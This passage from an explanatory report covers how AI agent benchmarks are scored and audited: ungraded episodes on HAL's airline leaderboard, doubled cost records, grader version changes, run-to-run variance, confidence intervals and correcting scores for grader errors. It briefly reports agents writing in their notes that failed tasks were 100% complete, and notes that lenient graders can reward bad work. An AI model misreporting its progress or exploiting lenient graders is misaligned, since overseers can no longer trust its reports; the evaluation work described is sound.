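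Removing broken tasks can lower a score as well as raise it. The best score on HAL's older *TAU-bench Airline* page was 56%, or 28 of 50 tasks, so the agent with that score must have passed at least two of the broken tasks.

### Episodes without a grade

Sometimes the agent finishes but the grader never runs. Suppose an agent attempts 100 episodes of the shop benchmark, and the grader scores 51 of them and passes 22.

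| What happens to the 49 ungraded episodes | Calculation | Accuracy rate |
|---|---|---|
| They count as failures | 22/100 | 22% |
| They are left out | 22/51 | 43% |
| Nothing is assumed about them | 22/100 to (22 + 49)/100 | 22% to 71% |

The 22% is right only if the agent failed all 49. The 43% assumes it would have passed the 49 at the same rate as the graded ones, which is doubtful when the agent's behaviour decides whether the grader runs. Full grading would have given a rate between 22% and 71%, but that range is too wide to be of much use.

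In AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues report such a range whenever an episode still can't be scored after a rerun. This happened in none of their 1,080 episodes, so their upper and lower figures are the same. It is usually best to grade the missing episodes from their stored logs.

Readers often can't tell that grades are missing. Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 widely used repositories for evaluating and training models, and none showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. In VisualWebArena, for instance, an unreadable reply from the judge raises an error, and the program drops the whole task. A scorer for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, labels an unreadable reply "not attempted", and one of the accuracy figures leaves out every question with that label.

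### The agent that HAL graded half the time

Liu recomputed parts of two leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, from their public files and found a real case close to the invented one. HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks, each with two scaffolds, Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and Generalist, HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are worse at customer service.

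Much of the gap came from the way Generalist ended its conversations. τ-bench's grader starts only when the agent calls a terminating tool or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited without waiting for a reply, so neither happened. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's, and HAL stored the ungraded episodes as failures.

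Liu replayed the agent's calls from the ungraded episodes and graded the result by the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. The table shows five of the nine models and gives Tool-Calling's scores after the same regrading.

| Model | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded | Tool-Calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
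| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| o3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The tie holds only on average. Generalist leads by about 10 points for two of the nine models and still trails for the other seven, though by 3 points or less for five of them. Each model has only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes, so the small gaps could be due to chance.

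Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have made the pass rate too high instead. If the 51% also holds for these 41 tasks, Generalist passed about 59% of its graded episodes and only about 27% of its ungraded ones. The correct rate was between the rate that counts ungraded episodes as failures and the rate that leaves them out, and finding it required grading the missing episodes.

Most of the rise came from tasks that need no change to the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. This smaller rise is more convincing evidence of lost work, because the agent's own calls include the required change in all 23 newly passed episodes. The comparison between scaffolds is still fair, since the same lenient rule applied to both.

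Liu also tested the replay on episodes that HAL had already graded. It reproduced the stored result for 97% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 84% of Generalist's. In nearly all the Generalist mismatches, the original grader had passed the episode and the replay failed it, so the corrected 0.43 may be slightly too low.

### Grader actions in the logs and costs counted twice

Two other errors at HAL affected the logs and the costs but not the verdicts. Liu found that in 68% of 2,334 airline records, HAL had stored the grader's replayed actions as the agent's. In 58 records, the log showed the full reference sequence even though the agent had made no tool calls, so any of the path measures would have given the agent a perfect score.

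HAL's tracing software often logged a model call twice, once for the outer function and once for the call it made to the model's provider, and HAL added the cost of both entries. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, HAL listed Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning at $149.98 when the run had cost $74.99. Because the errors were uneven, they made some agents look more expensive relative to others than they were, whereas doubling every cost would have left the ranking by cost unchanged.

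### New versions of the grader

A leaderboard can also mix scores from different versions of a grader. τ²-bench has a command that regrades stored episodes under new rules, and Liu tested it in three of the benchmark's domains.

| Domain | What changed | Warning to users | Effect of regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrections to the grading code | Yes | 4 of 136 pairs of submissions changed order, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth to a tie for fifth |
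| Airline | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Listed, but no warning about comparing scores | Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places |
| Telecom | The command misread four files | No | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking corrections were legitimate, and the developers published the rankings from before and after the changes. But comparing an old banking score with a new one would still have been misleading.

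In the four telecom files, the agent worked without a simulated customer. The command detected this mode by the agent's name, but these files recorded a slightly different name, so it rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every call to one of those tools then failed. The command printed warnings about the calls but no error, and then printed an ordinary-looking score. One model's score fell from 0.99 to 0.17.

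A builder can catch this kind of failure by first regrading some episodes with the version that originally graded them. If the new scores differ from the stored ones, the replay is at fault. The regrading command could also stop when too many replayed calls return results that differ from the log.

### HAL's response and Liu's proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard within five weeks. On the airline page, they now describe Generalist's scores as a lower bound that isn't directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. As of November 3, they had not recalculated the costs or changed the stored logs. The maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied, and an outside contributor's fix for the telecom error was still waiting for approval.

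Liu's own first analysis also contained an error. It missed 73 graded Generalist episodes because it searched only the end of each log for the grader's actions, which in those episodes were in the middle. Liu later posted a correction.

Besides labelling every action with its producer, Liu proposes four checks:

- Report the share of episodes that reached the grader. "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers immediately.
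- Add up costs from the outermost calls only, and show the ratio of the total over all logged calls to this figure. A ratio of exactly 2 suggests double counting.
- Name the version of the grader and the task data behind every score. After regrading, publish the scores from before and after.
- Put a list of known errors inside the downloadable archive, because people who already have the files may never see a notice on the website.

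Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards. The study covers only two, but this seems reasonable because many benchmarks grade episodes only when they end, and the repositories that Masters and colleagues examined would not have shown that a grade was missing.

### Repeated runs

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so its accuracy rate can vary between runs even when every episode is graded. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times on each of the 500 tasks, or 60,000 episodes in total. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a team that ran its agent once could easily mistake luck for a 2-point improvement.

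Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model choose its most likely next token every time, but the results still varied between runs. Small rounding differences on the servers can change a token, and that change can affect everything after it. In one pair of such runs, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and passed.

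Suppose the shop agent attempts its task n = 5 times and passes c = 3 times. Three measures summarise the runs:

- Mean rate = c / n
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that at least one of k attempts passes
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that all k attempts pass

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 2, there are ten ways to choose two of the five runs. Both runs fail in one of those pairs and both pass in three, so pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3, compared with a mean rate of 0.6.

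The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. The pass@k measure suits work where someone can recognise a good result, such as a patch the developer can test, while pass^k suits work where every attempt affects somebody, such as refunds. The mean rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which the choice of metric changes the conclusion. Further training raised a Qwen model's mean success rate on a set of business tasks, but its pass@5 and pass@20 showed no significant improvement. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

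For a whole benchmark, a builder should calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average over tasks. Calculating either one from the overall mean success rate gives the wrong answer. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues had a mean success rate of 34.4%. Raising that to the fifth power gives about 0.5%, but the agent's pass^5 was 15.5% because it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

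These measures also need more runs than k. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 8 of 10 runs, for a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The estimate is correct on average over many sets of ten runs, but a single set can be far off, because the estimate is 2.2% for 8 passes, 20% for 9 and 100% for 10. Averaging over many tasks helps, and so does choosing a k well below the number of runs.

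Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many times each agent must run the whole benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. They assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical in their experiment.

| True improvement | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how far the rate could be from the agent's true rate because of chance. For a pass rate p over n independent episodes, the Wilson interval is:

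(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If an agent passes 60 of 150 episodes, its rate is 40% and the Wilson interval runs from 32.5% to 48.0%. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result here but is unreliable when the rate is near 0% or 100%. For an agent that passes 0 of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

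HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page uses the term "confidence intervals" for the lowest and highest scores across an agent's runs. The range between those scores tends to widen with more runs, while a confidence interval narrows. Every agent on the page had only one run, so the two scores are the same. The top score, 56% of 50 tasks, has a Wilson interval of 42% to 69%, which includes the scores of the first 13 rows.

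The formula assumes that episodes are independent, but repeated runs of the same task aren't. Suppose the 150 episodes are 30 tasks with five runs each, and the agent always passes 12 of the tasks and always fails the other 18. It still passes 60 of 150 episodes, but the repeats add no information about how it would do on other tasks. The interval should be based on 12 passes in 30 tasks, which gives 24.6% to 57.7%.

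Real agents are usually somewhere between these extremes. Milletarì and Kundu divide the variance of the overall rate into two parts:

variance = τ²/M + q/(NM)

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, τ² is the variance of the true pass rates across tasks, and q is the average variance of a single run's result. More runs per task shrink only the term containing q, while more tasks shrink both terms. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, about a third of the correct value.

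The simplest correct way to estimate the standard error of the accuracy rate is to calculate each task's pass rate, take the standard deviation of those rates and divide it by √M, where M is the number of tasks. This treats the tasks as a random sample of similar ones. Enough runs can make the uncertainty about the agent's performance on these particular tasks arbitrarily small. But most readers want to know how the agent does on work outside the benchmark, and more runs can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

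Standard errors also help when two sources report different scores. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for the Inspect framework, reports 58.0% for GPT-5 on τ²-bench's airline tasks, while the official leaderboard reports 62.5%. Inspect Evals used one run per task and no message limit, while the leaderboard used four runs and a limit of 100 messages. The Inspect Evals score has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the 4.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. With a standard error that large, a real difference of several points could also go unnoticed.

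### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing only their overall rates leaves out useful information. Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 52.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 50 | 10 |
| A fails | 2 | 38 |

Both agents ran the same 100 tasks and got the same result on 88 of them, including 38 that both failed. Only the other 12 can show which agent is better, and A wins 10 of those. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Calculated from these paired results, the 8-point difference has a standard error of 3.4 points. If the two rates came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be 7 points, and the difference would be weak evidence that A is better.

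*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to whether an agent solved each task on every run, which shows whether a change made the agent more dependable. A builder comparing two agents with several runs per task can instead subtract one agent's pass rate from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error of those differences.

Task-by-task results also show declines that an average can hide. In Milletarì and Kundu's banking tasks, the extra training raised the Qwen model's mean rate from 47.9% to 62.4%. The model did better on 69 of the 104 tasks but worse on 28, so the new version might not be an improvement for someone who relied on it for one of those 28.

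A benchmark can rank agents reliably without ranking their models reliably. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 benchmarks and rated the reliability of their rankings from 0 to 1. Rankings of agents, each a particular combination of model and scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of models, which should hold for any scaffold, scored 0.15 to 0.84.

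Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the second kind of ranking by at most about 0.10, because HAL's benchmarks have only two or three scaffolds each. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

Some of the scaffold effects may be grading errors. Hardy and colleagues used HAL's airline results, and HAL has not changed the stored scores, so the data in their study probably count the ungraded Generalist episodes as failures. That wouldn't explain the low reliability on other benchmarks, but it's a reason to fix missing grades before estimating how much scaffolds matter.

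### What a report should disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differ by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds, and the researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite after an afternoon of reading. They then checked what twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

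| Information | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified the exact software environment. Some gave the tag of a Docker image (a packaged copy of the environment), but a developer can later attach the same tag to a different image. A digest, a fingerprint of the image's contents, always identifies the same image.

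The scores are approximate. One person assigned them and, for OSWorld and MLE-bench, read only the abstract and the code repository, so the full papers may disclose more. The scoring was also inconsistent. SWE-bench got 0.5 for its model settings partly because it didn't name the software that ran its open model, but AgentBench got 1 despite the same omission.

Other evidence suggests that reporting is poor. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined a sample of papers from 2024 to 2026 that use a judge model to compare systems. Only about 20% reported replication and 46% reported any uncertainty.

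The audit's template, together with the problems at HAL, suggests that a report should include:

- **Benchmark:** the version, the number of tasks and how they were chosen, the grader's version and the definition of a pass.
- **Agent:** the model and the date of the run, the scaffold's version, the system prompt, the tools, the sampling settings, the limits on steps and time, and the environment's digest. The date matters because companies can update a model without changing its name.
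- **Episodes:** how many started, reached the grader and passed, and how many were rerun or excluded, with the reasons.
- **Calculation:** the number of runs per task, how the runs were combined, what the average is over, and a confidence interval that allows for repeated tasks.
- **Cost:** tokens, tool calls, time and money, and whether the totals include failed and repeated runs.
- **Failures:** counts by type, such as refusals, loops, tool errors, timeouts and wrong end states.
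- **Results for each task and run:** a file that lists every verdict.

The last item is probably the most useful, because it lets readers remove broken tasks, choose another average or compare two agents task by task. Masters and colleagues recommend also publishing the full log of every run and a record of what each score leaves out. Liu's audit was possible only because HAL had published its logs. When privacy or licensing prevents publishing full logs, the list of verdicts is still small enough to publish with almost any score.

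## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the score

An accuracy rate can be wrong because the grader misjudged some episodes, even if the right episodes were counted and averaged sensibly. To estimate how many verdicts are wrong, someone has to check a sample of them against what the agents did. The same sample can help correct the score.

An audit has five steps:

1. Grade episodes whose correct verdict the builder already knows, including one from an agent that does nothing and one that follows the reference solution.
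2. Draw random samples of both the passes and the failures.
3. Have two people label each sampled episode without seeing the grader's verdict.
4. Separate the grader's mistakes from broken tasks and from cases that the log can't settle.
5. Publish the original score and the corrected score together.

### Episodes with a known result

As with AGIBenchmark, the reference solution should pass every task and the do-nothing agent should fail, which it didn't always do on τ-bench.

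Both of these episodes are easy to grade, so the builder also needs harder ones. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, makes three test episodes from each recording of a person doing a task. The full recording should pass, while an empty episode and a near miss should fail. The near miss stops just before the last required action and gives no answer. In the shop task, it would end after the three correct products were featured but before the chart was drawn.

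A model that has read the grader's code can write even harder test cases. *Veritas* (2026) audited 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam this way and ran each test solution against the real grader. In 27 of the tasks, the grader accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. One grader checked a list of genes but calculated precision only over the genes that belonged on it, so adding wrong genes didn't lower an agent's score. Such tests reveal mistakes a grader can make, but measuring how often it makes them requires real episodes.

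The equivalent test for a rubric is to grade an expert's work with it. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) graded the task authors' solutions, and the average score was 96.2%, so its rubrics deduct about 4% from work that should be nearly perfect.

### Drawing the sample

Reading the most suspicious episodes helps reviewers find the grader's errors, but the error rate in those episodes is a poor estimate of the overall rate. Suppose a model flags 10 of the shop benchmark's 60 failures as suspicious, and reviewers find that 6 of the 10 were actually correct. They also read 20 of the other 50 failures and find that 1 was correct. Pooling the two groups gives 7 errors in 30 episodes, which scales to 14 among the 60 failures. But each unflagged episode in the sample represents 2.5 episodes, so the right estimate is 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 errors.

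Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this kind of weighting in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to test models that scan logs for faulty tasks. They aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged logs per benchmark. Hall and Thompson (2026) found in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that models raise more false alarms as one tries to catch more of the real problems, so people still need to review logs when models scan them.

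A small sample can't show that an error is rare. If 5% of passes are wrong, a random sample of 59 still has about a 5% chance of containing no wrong ones. Reviewers also miss some flaws, so the sample must be larger. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes about 75 logs with no flaws found if the reviewers detect 80% of flaws, and about 120 if the reviewer is a model that detects half.

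### Labelling it

The reviewers should get the grader's passes and failures shuffled together. If they get only failures, they know the verdict on each one, even if nobody shows it to them.

*Back to Basics* sampled 120 episodes based on the verdicts of its two graders, a judge model and a set of verifiers, and hid both verdicts from the person who labelled the episodes. In 60 of the episodes, only one grader had given a pass. The person agreed with the pass in 53 of those, so the stricter verdict was usually wrong.

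Some tasks need expert reviewers. *FrontierPhysics* had each task's author explain why three runs by GPT-6 Astra had failed, and other reviewers then checked the explanations against the logs. This process found correct results that the grader had failed, and the paper concludes that finding such errors takes both expertise and time. The task authors knew the verdicts and may have wanted to defend their own rubrics, but few people without a physics background could have reviewed the runs.

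Each finding has a different effect on the score:

| What the reviewers find | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The grader failed a correct episode | Add a pass |
| The grader passed an incorrect episode | Remove a pass |
| Nobody could have completed the task as supplied | Leave the task out for every agent |
| The log doesn't show whether the agent succeeded | Report a range |

### An audit of 150 failures

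In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted recorded failures into such categories. They sampled 150 public logs of episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures, spread across different agents or types of application.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader wrong | Task broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
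| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure labels were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Grader errors account for 10.7 percentage points of that total and broken tasks for 4.7.

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's answer matching rejected correct answers, such as a list of the five posts that recommended a single book. AssistantBench's tasks use the open web, where one agent ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. A better grader would fix the WebArena errors but not the AssistantBench ones.

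The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no detected errors in 24 failures, but its true error rate could be as high as 14%. WebArena's could be between 10% and 42%.

GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately labelled all 150 episodes, using the same written instructions and the screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 episodes on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. Where the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. The other 46 episodes kept the label both models had given.

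This method concentrates human effort on the hard cases, which people also found hard to judge. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups and only 0.19 to 0.32 between people and models. On the 104 shared episodes, raters considered between 7.7% (the Claude model) and 20.2% (one of the human groups) of the verdicts wrong. The overall interval of 10.4% to 22.0% accounts for random variation in which episodes were chosen but not for this disagreement, so the real uncertainty is larger.

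The labels also depended on what the log contained. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 grader errors instead of 14, and the Claude model found 6 instead of 10. A benchmark that doesn't save screenshots may therefore appear to have a better grader than it does.

The 15.3% is a share of failures, not of all episodes. If an agent passes 30 of 100 tasks, then at the overall rates about 7.5 of its 70 failures would be correct work that the grader rejected, and 3.3 would be on broken tasks. Adding the 7.5 to its passes and removing the 3.3 from the total gives a corrected score of 37.5 out of 96.7, or about 39%. Counting the unclear episodes as passes would raise it to 41%. A stronger agent would need its own audit, since its failures would probably include a larger share of grader errors.

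### A review of every failure on WebArena-Lite

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* covers every failure instead of a sample. GPT-5.5 attempted all 165 tasks in this shorter version of WebArena under four settings. The model had a running memory of its progress in every setting, and in two it also had written hints about how to do the tasks.

| Setting | Original passes | Passes after review | Increase |
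|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, up to 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 5.45 points |
| Memory and hints, up to 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 7.27 points |
| Memory, up to 25 actions | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 8.49 points |
| Memory and hints, up to 25 actions | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 7.27 points |

Reviewers changed a failure to a pass only if the evidence showed that the agent had done the task. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text, a different order when order didn't matter, and changes to the website that the grader had missed. In one case, the agent found a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes but failed because of formatting errors in its final actions.

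The reviewers relied most on the state of the website, followed by screenshots, the results of the agent's actions and its final answer. They gave the least weight to the agent's own notes, which was sensible. In the last setting, 102 runs were still failures after the review, and in 7 of those the agent had written in its notes that the task was 100% complete.

The corrections also changed the comparison between settings. With memory alone, the original score fell by six tasks when the limit rose from 15 actions to 25, which made the extra actions look harmful. After the review, the difference was one task. At 15 actions, the hints made no difference to the original score, but they raised the corrected score by three tasks. Each setting had only one run per task, so none of these differences is reliable. They still show that grading errors can affect some settings more than others, even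 when the underlying model is the same.

Both audits and CORE-Bench's manual regrading checked only failures, so they could only raise scores. Other work found that WebArena's grader also passes wrong answers, which neither audit could have detected. The 38.2% in the last row therefore adds the missing passes but still includes the undeserved ones.

Wrong passes can be especially harmful if developers use the same grader to train agents. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that a wrong failure withholds a reward and may slow learning, while a wrong pass can teach the agent to repeat bad work. The paper recommends reporting the two kinds of error separately.

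### Correcting in both directions

Suppose an agent attempts 100 episodes and the grader passes 40. Reviewers check random samples of the passes and the failures:

| Grader's verdict | Episodes | Checked | Wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40 | 20 | 3 | 40 × 3/20 = 6 |
| Fail | 60 | 30 | 5 | 60 × 5/30 = 10 |

The corrected number of passes is 40 + 10 − 6 = 44. Reviewers who checked only the failures would have reported 50.

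To find the standard error, the auditor first calculates a variance for each row:

variance = N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

Here N is the number of episodes with that verdict, n is the number checked, and p is the share of the checked verdicts that were wrong. The term 1 − n/N shrinks as reviewers check more of the group and reaches zero when they have checked all of it. The variances are 5.4 for the passes and 8.6 for the failures. Their sum is 14.0, and its square root is about 3.7.

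The 95% interval runs from about 37 to 51. It includes the original score of 40, so the audit doesn't establish that the overall score was too low, although it does show that the grader makes both kinds of mistake. The interval covers only these 100 episodes and would need to be wider to support a claim about other tasks.

The grader's verdicts are useful even though several were wrong. If the reviewers had ignored them and labelled 50 randomly chosen episodes, the standard error would have been about 5.0 instead of 3.7.

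### Correcting with known error rates

A builder who already knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct a score without new labels. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways an episode can pass. Either it is correct and the grader recognises this, or it is incorrect and the grader misses the fault:

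observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the observed rate is 0.40, the sensitivity 0.85 and the specificity 0.95, the true rate is 0.35/0.80, or about 0.44.

Whether the grader overrates or underrates an agent depends on the agent's true success rate. With this grader, an agent that never succeeds scores 5% and one that always succeeds scores 85%. The grader overrates agents with a true rate below 25% and underrates those above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, which puts the threshold at 75%. A judge this lenient would overrate most agents on a hard benchmark.

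The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect episodes equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error. Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge, which passed nearly everything, had a J of only 0.09. No formula can make its score reliable, because an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would change the corrected rate by about 11 points.

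The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

In this formula:

- p is the observed rate over n episodes.
- θ is the corrected rate.
- q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ correct episodes.
- q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ incorrect ones.

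Suppose the 0.40 comes from 500 episodes, and people labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect episodes to measure the grader's error rates. The standard error is 2.2 points for the uncorrected rate and 4.5 points for the corrected one. Grading more episodes could only reduce the corrected rate's standard error to about 3.5 points, because the grader's error rates would still be estimated from only 100 labelled episodes.

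The best split of labels between correct and incorrect episodes depends on the grader. For an example judge that passes 30% of episodes, Lee and colleagues' rule gives about four times as many incorrect episodes as correct ones. They recommend starting with about ten of each to estimate the error rates roughly, then choosing the rest accordingly.

If people are labelling episodes anyway, it can be better to report their labels directly. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the same number of labels to correct a judge that grades an unlimited number of responses. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the formula implies that both must be above about 85% for the corrected judge to be more precise than the labels alone, and even then it is more precise only for some true rates. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and none was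 accurate enough to improve on reporting the labels directly.

### When error rates differ between agents

The formula assumes that the grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every agent. If agent A writes its answers as full sentences and agent B writes bare values, a string-matching grader could fail far more of A's correct answers than B's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
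| True rate | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Observed rate | 0.425 | 0.464 |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity, 0.875 | 0.455 | 0.502 |
| Corrected with each agent's own sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The observed rates put the agents in the wrong order. Correcting both with the same sensitivity widens B's false lead from 3.9 points to 4.7. Only the separate corrections recover the true rates.

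Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the labelled set has a different share of correct answers from the test set. This is useful because builders often collect labels from tasks that are easier or harder than those in the test set. But the formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, and using the same judge and prompt doesn't guarantee that.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal in real data. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better.

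| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |

The shared correction was the worst estimate, and its 95% interval excluded the true value for both judges. The separate corrections were too uncertain to be useful, with intervals about 100 points wide. Both judges were very poor at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4 31B.

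Fiedler also tried PPI++, which starts from human labels of each model's own answers and gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. PPI++ correctly ranked the better model first but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

These were single answers to exam questions, and agents' logs vary much more. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) explains how a judge can favour one agent without knowing which agent it is grading. For example, the judge may be worse at grading long episodes, and one agent may take more steps than another on the same task. An error rate measured on one agent's episodes then doesn't apply to the other's.

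An earlier analysis tested three judges on AgentRewardBench's web-agent episodes. The judges' sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of episodes, but 18% to 48% on the longest third, which included episodes that hit the step limit. Length itself may not be the cause, since long episodes probably differ in other ways too. Either way, the judges would wrongly fail many successful runs by an agent that works slowly.

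Ameur and colleagues give a formula for the bias that remains after a shared correction:

bias = [θ × (agent's sensitivity − shared sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (shared specificity − agent's specificity)] / shared J

The bias is 0.50 × (0.80 − 0.875) / 0.825, or about −0.045, for agent A and about +0.042 for agent B. The corrected scores put the agents in the wrong order when the biases differ by more than the true rates. Here the biases differ by 0.087 and the true rates by 0.04.

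Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote isn't a reliable fix. If the judge is right 80% of the time on short episodes and 40% of the time on long ones, voting raises its accuracy on the short ones and lowers it on the long ones. The gap between the two agents could then grow.

### Auditing every agent at random

The remedy that Ameur and colleagues recommend is to have people label a random sample of each agent's episodes. Every episode must have a known chance of selection above zero. The estimate for an agent is the average over all its episodes of:

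- the predicted result, for an episode that nobody checked
- the predicted result + (human label − predicted result) / chance of selection, for an episode that someone checked

The 100-episode correction above is a simple case. If the prediction is just the grader's verdict and each episode has a 50% chance of being selected, every error the reviewers find counts twice. The five episodes wrongly marked as failures add 10 and the three wrongly marked as passes subtract 6, which again gives 44.

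This method uses the grader's errors on each agent's own logs, so it doesn't assume that the grader makes similar mistakes on other agents. It remains unbiased even if the grader's predictions are bad, although bad predictions make it less precise. It needs correct human labels and a random selection of logs, so reviewers can't swap a tedious log for a shorter one.

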